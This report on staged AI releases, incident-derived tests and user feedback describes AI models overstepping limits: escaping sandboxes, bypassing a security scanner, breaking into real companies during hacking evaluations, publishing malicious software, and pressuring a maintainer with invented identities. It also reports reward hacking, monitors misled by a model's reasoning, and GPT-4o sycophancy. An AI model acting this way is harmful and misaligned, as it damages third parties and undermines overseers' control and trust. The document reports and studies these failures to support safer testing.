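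The July card compares simulations of the old and new models with each other, which should cancel some of the errors they share. It forecast about the same amount of harmful content overall, but a 40 per cent rise in sexual content, from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies. It also forecast about 30 per cent fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI called a change significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10 per cent of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories at once. The card reported four significant changes. With about 20 categories, as in the study, chance alone would produce about two on average, and sometimes more.

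OpenAI has said it will prioritize scoring its forecasts in future cards. When it improves the simulation between releases, it could run the old graders once more on the new model's real conversations, so readers could at least see how the last forecast turned out.

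## Limited release, and how failures in use become new tests

Developers need to put a new model into real use to learn how people will respond to it over weeks, because replayed conversations and simulated customers cannot show this. A staged release limits the harm the model can do in the meantime. Typically, the model first runs alongside the existing system without showing its output to users. Then the company's staff use it, followed by a small share of customers, and finally everyone.

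### The stages of a release

| Stage | What the developer measures | What widens access | What triggers a pause or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The new model's answers to live requests, compared with the existing system's | No more serious errors than the existing system makes | Dangerous answers where the existing system was right |
| Internal use | Unwanted actions, monitoring alerts, staff complaints | Few serious actions, and monitors that catch them | A serious action that earlier tests missed or safeguards failed to stop |
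| Small share of users | Misbehaviour rate, complaints and completed tasks, compared with users of the old version | Rates below the threshold for an agreed period | A rate above the threshold, or a single grave incident |
| General access | The same rates over time, rare incidents, new kinds of use | – | A serious new failure that safeguards cannot quickly contain |

In a silent trial, the new model receives live requests, but people see only the existing system's answers, so a bad answer from the new model harms nobody. The trial uses current requests and the real product's software, which removes two sources of error in OpenAI's forecasts. But nobody reacts to the new model's answers, so reviewers cannot see how a conversation would have continued. Agents are even harder to test this way. A silent agent can propose to delete a file but cannot delete it, so reviewers never learn what it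 would have done next.

Internal use lets the model act on systems that the company controls, among people who can report a problem at once. Failures can still be serious. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a researcher asking an early version of that Anthropic model to end one evaluation. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. According to the wiki entry *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment check before staff could use the model as an agent. However, employees are a poor sample of the public, because few of them are children, seriously ill or trying to commit fraud.

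The next group can be a random share of users or a chosen set of partners. A random share is better for estimating rates, because it resembles the public and the developer can compare it with everyone still using the old version. It also has to be large enough to reveal rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a trial with 2,000 conversations will probably miss the failure, while one with 200,000 should turn up about 20 cases. Chosen partners are better for containing misuse. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first.

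A developer can also give different groups different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes an intermediate arrangement that widens access through a better safeguard rather than a longer record of good behaviour. Customers receive particular outputs, such as a patch for a software flaw, without direct access to the model.

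### Pausing and rolling back

Staff can pause use of a new version while they investigate a failure, or roll back to the previous one, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o overly flattering. Both are easier during a limited release, when few people depend on the new version.

Developers can roll back training too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They resumed training from a checkpoint saved before either behavior appeared and changed the training tasks to keep the model from learning them again.

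In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. The February rollback set Anthropic back only three days because somebody noticed the fault early. A fault found after release could have required repeating much more of the training.

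### Google's phases for health AI

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google fits limited release into the life of a medical product. The paper divides that life into three phases: developing the base model, developing the product, and monitoring after release.

One example is a tool that drafts the summary a hospital writes when a patient goes home. In the first phase, testers examine the base model's medical knowledge and general safety. In the second, they work through how a doctor uses the tool and what could go wrong at each step. The main risk is a false or missing fact, such as an allergy left out of the summary. Benchmarks, automatic graders and clinicians help to assess accuracy, safety and usefulness. As the product nears release, the second phase often ends in a silent trial, a clinical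 pilot or a staged rollout.

In a silent trial of the summary tool, the model could draft a summary for every departing patient while doctors kept writing their own. Reviewers could then count the allergies the model missed. A pilot on a few wards would test whether a hurried doctor notices that a fluent draft has left something out. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend usability testing at this point, because people need time to learn a new tool.

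They set no pass marks for these stages. They want clinicians and developers to agree on marks for each product according to its risks, because a universal cut-off would be arbitrary. This is sensible, but it also lets a team choose a mark that its product already meets. Marks based on expert opinion are also inconsistent. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that two physicians commonly differ by 30 to 40 per cent or more in a given rating task.

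After release, the developer watches for changes in the system's behaviour, and the hospital checks that the tool is safe in its daily work. They are unlikely to learn enough from complaints alone. Users change their requests and expectations as they gain experience, so use in the sixth month of a pilot may differ from use in the first. The hospital is more likely to notice an error such as a missed allergy, but only the developer can change the model, so it would help them to agree in advance who can demand a rollback and how quickly it must happen.

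### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had built the model to work on its own for very long periods. Staff began using it under monitoring, and it soon misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured.

One failure came during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, was supposed to prevent this. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result. OpenAI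 could suspend the model and quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked the attempt, but the model found a way around it and stated openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so.

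OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. It paused internal access and built tests, called incident-derived evaluations, from the failures seen in real use. OpenAI designed them to provoke the same kinds of behaviour over longer tasks than the old tests covered. The company reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures.

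OpenAI also traced part of the problem to memory. Its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so they could stop following a restriction hours after it was given. Training the model to retain instructions kept it within its limits for longer. Like the better fixes in Anthropic's blackmail experiments, this training targeted a cause that many failures might share.

OpenAI then added a monitor that reads the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the record and may let the work continue. The company also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. This design puts a good deal of trust in users, who presumably want the task finished and may become used to false alarms. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since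 been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards added. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

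The replay is limited evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI used only a small set of situations and did not publish how many there were or what share of actions was caught. The model's behavior varies between runs, so a second attempt might have been harmless even without the safeguards. OpenAI also could not perfectly reconstruct the original environments, so a failure that depended on a colleague's files or a half-finished job might not recur if those were missing.

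The severity ratings are also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command happened to time out before it ran. In another, it tried without good reason to access other employees' machines, and failed. If a developer rates such actions by their results, it will count some near misses as minor.

OpenAI's account supports the claim that limited, monitored use exposed failures while the company could still contain most of their effects, and that those failures led to specific repairs. It is much weaker evidence that the repaired system is safe for wider use, because the lack of serious incidents covers only a few weeks of work by a limited group of staff, who knew about the earlier problems.

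### When the testing did the harm

On 21 July 2026, a day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed a worse failure. Several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and had entered Hugging Face's live systems.

Anthropic responded by reviewing its records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Six runs had led to unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. In all six, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,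 the company that ran the test environment.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target, broke into the company's systems and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. In a fifth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded the system was real.

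In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of programming tools, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to go further into that company's systems. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The UK's AISI had a related failure in the same week. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software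 project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped everything within an hour, but the behaviour had already been going on for three days. The team was alerted by general security monitoring because AISI had built no monitoring for the evaluation itself. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance.

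One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The failures in the 10 runs were therefore not independent, and the number of affected runs is weak evidence of how often a model would start such behaviour on its own.

### How Anthropic revised its explanation

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had treated the internet as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, it withdrew much of that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on the model's statements.

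Anthropic reran its models from chosen points in the original records, changing the evidence each time to see what affected their behavior. Stronger signs that the internet was real did little to stop Mythos 5, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless about harm and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which the company calls biased reasoning.

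Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded mainly to whether it had permission. It attacked or explored the real company's systems in about 69 per cent of reruns. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old barely changed the rate, which was then about 67 per cent. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut it to about 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the user cut it to zero. This suggests an easy fix for this model, which is to tell it exactly what it may and may not access.

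The research model had stopped its attack, and Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign. But the model continued the attack on most reruns, so the original good outcome may have been luck.

The search had also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it while assembling records for METR, which is to investigate independently. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. It tried to end it seven more times, and eventually broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity.

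Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. That gap may have affected which version of Mythos 5 it released. Anthropic had trained two versions, one of them with extra tasks that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company was used to seeing, and staff found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers the choice a mistake.

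### Tests built from the incidents

Anthropic then built new tests around the conditions that had mattered in earlier failures. In one, the model does a simulated hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. In another, it cannot finish an ordinary technical task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. An automated auditor simulates the model's environment and adapts to what the model does.

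| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did unusually badly in the hacking exercise, and Mythos 5.1 did far better. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 or 4.7, so most of the progress on this test was a recovery from Mythos 5's poor result. Attempts to leave the sandbox fell more clearly across the newer models, but a score of zero did not mean that the behaviour had gone. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident the company rates as low in severity.

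Anthropic warns against reading the percentages as real-world rates. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such impossible tasks arise in ordinary use. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they treated some part of the situation as fake in their reasoning, as it was in these tests. This only partly excuses the behaviour, because Mythos 5 had reasoned in a similar way on the real internet.

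The company also ran its monitors over the records of the first three incidents, much as OpenAI had done with its own failures, but Anthropic published figures. Its filters against cyber misuse would have blocked all three. A monitor that reviews sessions afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack, since it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, the share rose to about 50 per cent. The model's claims that everything was simulated had misled the monitor as well. A general accuracy score could hardly have revealed this, which is a good argument for testing safeguards on real failures.

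### Changes to testing, and the November results

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. By the end of August it had a classifier that monitors for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes. Axios reported on 1 September that most of the paused work had resumed, though some training tasks remained on hold until staff could review them.

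Outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution within its permitted limits.
- State those limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as descriptions of the environment.
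- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes beyond the limits.

Most of these changes follow directly from the incidents. Anthropic had falsely told Claude that it had no internet access. It could instead have told Claude not to use the internet, which would have been a sound instruction whether or not Claude had access. AISI made similar changes. It now has to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. OpenAI set out plans for tighter security in its own report in late August, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, having already paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

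The reassessment continued into October, when Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI tests had been severe, involving overreach and dishonesty, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the company found the new model less likely to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests.

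This fits Anthropic's explanation that better training tasks make models more likely to stop. But it does not show that the tasks were the cause, because a new model usually differs from earlier ones in many other ways. Mythos 5.1 also had a clean score in simulation but lapsed with an outside tester, which is another reason for caution.

Developers run cybersecurity evaluations many thousands of times, so even a rare tendency to escape would probably show up eventually. The improved model therefore still needs the stronger sandboxes and live monitoring. These safeguards would matter most if the next failure, like this one, arose under conditions nobody had thought to test.

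## What users report back, and what users are told

Developers rely largely on users to learn that a model's answers have become slightly worse since last week, or that it flatters people in ways they enjoy. A developer can set an alarm for an agent that leaves its sandbox, but has no comparable alarm for these problems.

### What users send back

| Information | What it detects | What it misses | Who consents | What it can become |
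|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A change in how much people like the answers | Harm that users enjoy or do not notice | The user, by clicking | A reward in training |
| Written report | A particular fault and how it arose | Faults that users cannot recognise | The user, by sending it | A test that reproduces the fault |
| Sample of conversations | How common a fault is, even among people who never complain | What happens after the chat ends | The account holder, through privacy settings | A misbehaviour rate, test prompts or training data |
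| Comparison between versions | Differences in ratings and use between two groups | Any effect the developer does not measure | Usually nobody, beyond accepting the terms of use | A decision to release or withhold |
| Bug bounty | Ways past a safeguard | Ordinary faults in ordinary use | Participants, who sign up | Training data for filters |

Users often consent to more than their actions suggest. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when someone rates an answer, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, unlinked from the user's ID, and may train on it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but not on business customers' data unless they opt in. If someone who has opted out rates an answer, the feedback OpenAI receives still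 includes the whole conversation. Other people mentioned in the conversation, such as a colleague or a sick parent, have no say in whether it is shared.

These settings also affect what a developer can learn. If doctors mostly use business accounts, for example, a sample of individuals' conversations will contain little of their work.

Few users give feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which just under 4 per cent contained feedback, some of it no more specific than "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular users and found four barriers to good feedback, including the difficulty of verifying an answer. In a second study, 20 people gave more and better feedback when the chat window included tools to help them.

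Written complaints can be very useful when they do arrive. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 70 per cent of cases without the complaint and 89 per cent with it. For a small model, the figures were 26 and 53 per cent. But not every complaint should change the model for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a filter that classed only about 48 per cent of complaints as applying to all users with the same question. The rest included matters of taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

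They also found a reason developers might undervalue complaints. They asked another model to judge pairs of revisions in which only the one based on the complaint had fixed the problem, and it preferred the large model's corrected answer only 34 per cent of the time. That figure is uncertain because the automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed poorly with human reviewers on real conversations. The check was much more reliable in a separate experiment with deliberately planted errors, where the judge still chose correctly only 55 per cent of the time. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) had called such feedback noisy as a training signal. Some of it surely is, but a developer that relies on an AI judge may discard complaints that would have improved its model.

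### Faults that users noticed first

In early August 2025, people began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the model. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests, but a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour.

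Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which makes each voluntary report more valuable. Another bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

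Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes. One lowered the model's default amount of reasoning. Another contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. The third added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. The changes affected different users on different dates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause, and at first neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems.

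The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. The company now plans to test every change to the prompt broadly and to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public.

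### Ratings as a reward

Ratings are easier to count than written complaints, so they are tempting to use as a reward in training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this at Meta, using the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the company's chatbot. About one message in a thousand receives this reaction. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They used its score as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot among real users.

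| Weight on hearts | Hearts received, compared with baseline | Helpfulness score, compared with baseline | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as a conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts learned to end conversations unnecessarily, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. The reward model also penalised some valid refusals, since people seldom react warmly to them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract this penalty.

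The reward model's scores had closely tracked changes in the number of hearts from real users (correlation 0.95) across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn hearts. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the score as one check before release, alongside tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The other tests are essential because relying on the score alone would have favoured the version that kept saying goodbye.

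### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts. An update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They included changes to memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

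OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

Before release, the automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some experienced staff who talked to it reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

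None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company weighed its testers' unease against favourable results and released the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

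The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared. It measured whether people liked the model, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on what people liked, so the trial was likely to have the same flaw it was meant to detect. The staff's impressions were more independent evidence, even though nobody could quantify them.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

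OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called this explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second one to a good report on a service outage.

OpenAI then committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests and planned an early trial for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. The commitment to act on testers' judgement is probably the most valuable of these changes, because an attentive tester might notice problems that a sycophancy test doesn't cover.

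### Testing longer interactions

OpenAI also admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. One flattering reply may do little harm, but similar replies every evening could change what someone does when they are deciding whether to cut off a relative. A test that marks each reply separately would miss this effect.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version that readily endorsed their actions, and others to one that did not. Those who used the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher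 in quality and trusted it more, so a developer choosing between the two by ratings would have picked the flattering one. The experiment measured people's intentions straight after a single conversation, so it does not show what they did later or how months of use would affect them.

Longer tests are harder to run. A developer can combine real conversations with surveys of the people who had them. This requires sensitive data, and it is hard to separate the chatbot's effect from people's reasons for turning to it. A controlled trial over several weeks can separate the two, but it is slow, and researchers may have to expose people to the harm they want to measure. Tests with simulated users are quick and put nobody at risk, but simulated users have no real beliefs or relationships that a chatbot could change.

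The case for testing longer conversations depends mainly on what happens to the user. Longer conversations may add little when the aim is to forecast what the model will write, as in OpenAI's preliminary attempts to simulate several turns. A developer cannot delay every weekly update for a month-long study. The best use of such a study may be to find out which patterns in a model's replies affect people, so that the developer can quickly test each candidate model for those patterns.

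### When users' choices act as a hidden reward

Users can influence a model's training without rating anything, because they post the answers they like online and discard the others, and developers collect text from the web to train later models. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, simulated this process with a small model, Qwen3 4B, and three kinds of planning puzzle. In one, Blocksworld, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

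Each generation of the model tried 1,000 puzzles of each kind. A program stood in for the users, checking every solution and keeping only those that worked. If several solutions to the same puzzle worked, it kept the shortest. The researchers trained the next generation on all the solutions kept so far. They repeated the whole experiment three times and averaged the results.

| Puzzle | Solved by the original model, of 1,000 | Solved by the fifth generation, of 1,000 |
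|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52 | 154 |
| Rovers | 41 | 206 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 97 |

The selection mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained on unselected Blocksworld solutions, the fifth generation solved only 79 puzzles, despite having more than eleven times as many training examples. Later generations also found longer plans. The researchers trained and tested on the same puzzles, so the models could have memorised earlier solutions. But memorisation would not explain the newly solved puzzles, because the training data contained no solutions to them.

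Corrêa and colleagues also proved that training on selected answers is a special case of reinforcement learning. The standard method REINFORCE adjusts a model in the direction

(1/N) Σ Rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives answer yᵢ to puzzle xᵢ, and ∇ gives the change in the model's parameters that would raise the probability fastest. N is the number of answers and Rᵢ is the reward for each. If the reward is 1 for a kept answer and 0 for a discarded one, the discarded answers drop out of the sum. What remains points in the same direction as ordinary training on the kept answers.

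Based on this result, they warn that people who choose which answers to share are in effect setting an unwritten reward. This reward may conflict with the developer's safety training, and any bias in the selection could build up over generations. For example, if people prefer to share flattering answers, later models might learn to flatter. The experiment did not test this, because its "users" were a program that only checked whether plans worked.

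This would be harder to correct than the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could reduce the weight it gave to thumbs-up ratings, but no developer controls what people post. Opting out of training in ChatGPT's settings does not stop someone else from posting the same conversation online.

### A feedback loop for emergency call-takers

A smaller system shows what a developer can do when someone checks every report. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a tool for training emergency call-takers in Nashville. A language model plays the caller, and the system marks the trainee against 1,651 requirements from the emergency service's rules. In six months, 190 people used the tool in 1,120 training sessions.

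A trainee who thinks the system has made a mistake can report it during or after a session. Quality assurance staff, who know the rules but did not build the system, compare the report with the recording, the activity log and the system's explanation of its mark. They pass critical faults to the developers, who fix them in weekly development cycles.

About 28 per cent of the error reports turned out to describe the trainee's own mistake. One trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying an address. The recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address but not checked the spelling or the nearest cross-street. Accepting the complaint would have made the training less strict.

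The complaints still contained useful information about how the system treated people. Trainees found the long lists of failures discouraging, so the team added praise for what the trainees had done well and left the difficulty unchanged. Among people given very complex scenarios, the session completion rate rose from 76 to 89 per cent.

All participants gave informed consent and could opt out of a session without penalty, and the system had no access to real emergency calls. This approach works partly because written rules determine who is right. A company that runs a general chatbot receives far more complaints and has no such rules for most of them. Chen and Ma have also not yet shown that the trainees handle real calls better.

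### What companies tell users and firms

OpenAI publishes system cards for its big launches, but people also need to know about the smaller changes in between. GPT-4o had five major updates in ChatGPT in the year between its launch and the sycophantic update in April, so a card written at launch could not have described the model people were using. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and did not actively announce it, and the release notes gave too little information. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

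When something goes wrong, companies have to choose between telling users quickly and telling them everything. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a 9 September notice on its status page, named two models affected by one of the August bugs, gave the dates and thanked users for their reports. Three days later, Anthropic withdrew the faulty change from a third model, Opus 3, after noticing complaints that fitted the same bug. The full postmortem explained the causes and the delays. The early notice was incomplete, but it let firms check straight away whether their own bad results fell within the affected dates.

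Firms that build products on a model can often request a fixed version, so that updates do not change their product. The model then stays the same, but the systems that run it can still change. The August 2025 bugs made answers worse even though the models had not changed. In the 2026 incident, by contrast, the faults were in Claude Code and related products, and firms that used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

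A firm therefore needs its own regression tests, and should run them regularly and before switching to a new version. A travel company, for instance, could keep a few hundred past questions with agreed answers and run them every night. Firms can also share evaluation data with OpenAI, which uses it to measure quality and inform later testing and training. This may make later models suit the firm better, but the firm should hold some questions back for its own tests.

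### What a useful report contains

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and its parent government department, ISED, recommends that reports explain an evaluation's purpose, the kind of use it represents, how the testers chose the questions and marked the answers, and which model version and settings they tested. Reports should also disclose the uncertainty in the results and any ties between the testers and the developer.

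In the guidance's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent for its accuracy. If a competing model scores 87, the difference could easily be due to chance, and a customer who buys it for its higher score may gain nothing.

ISED also advises testers to withhold attack methods, dangerous material and part of the test set. Developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it, but the public should get a general description that doesn't help anyone exploit it.

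OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o episode explain its decisions but include few measurements. Neither gives a rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update, so users cannot tell how much worse the model became or how much the rollback helped. Some system cards give misbehaviour rates, but these are usually averages over many kinds of conversation, so a pharmacist cannot learn from them how often the model will be wrong about drug interactions. Readers also seldom learn how a card's forecasts turned out.

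Someone who reports a fault usually cannot find out whether the report led to a new test or a change in training. Many software projects let people follow a bug report until somebody fixes the bug. AI developers could do the same for serious written reports, though they could hardly do so for every thumbs-down rating.

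## Why a test loses value with repeated use

When a developer turns a user's report into a test, it usually runs that test on every later version. The scores tend to improve, but the model may have improved less than the scores have. The developer may have picked a version that scored best by chance. The test questions may have got into the training data, or the developer may have trained on very similar cases. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently because of it. All of these can produce the same inflated score, but they need different remedies.

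### Luck in choosing a version

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a chatbot, each of which gives harmful answers to exactly 5 per cent of a certain kind of request. It tests each version on 1,000 prompts. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays from the true rate by chance, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069,

or about 0.7 percentage points. About two times in three, a single version will score between 4.3 and 5.7 per cent. But the best of 20 independent results falls, on average, almost 1.9 standard errors below the true rate, so the winner will appear to fail only about 3.7 per cent of the time. The apparent gain of 1.3 points is pure luck, and a new set of prompts would put the rate back at about 5 per cent.

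| Versions compared, all with a true rate of 5% | Average best score on 1,000 prompts | Average best score on 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 4.5% |

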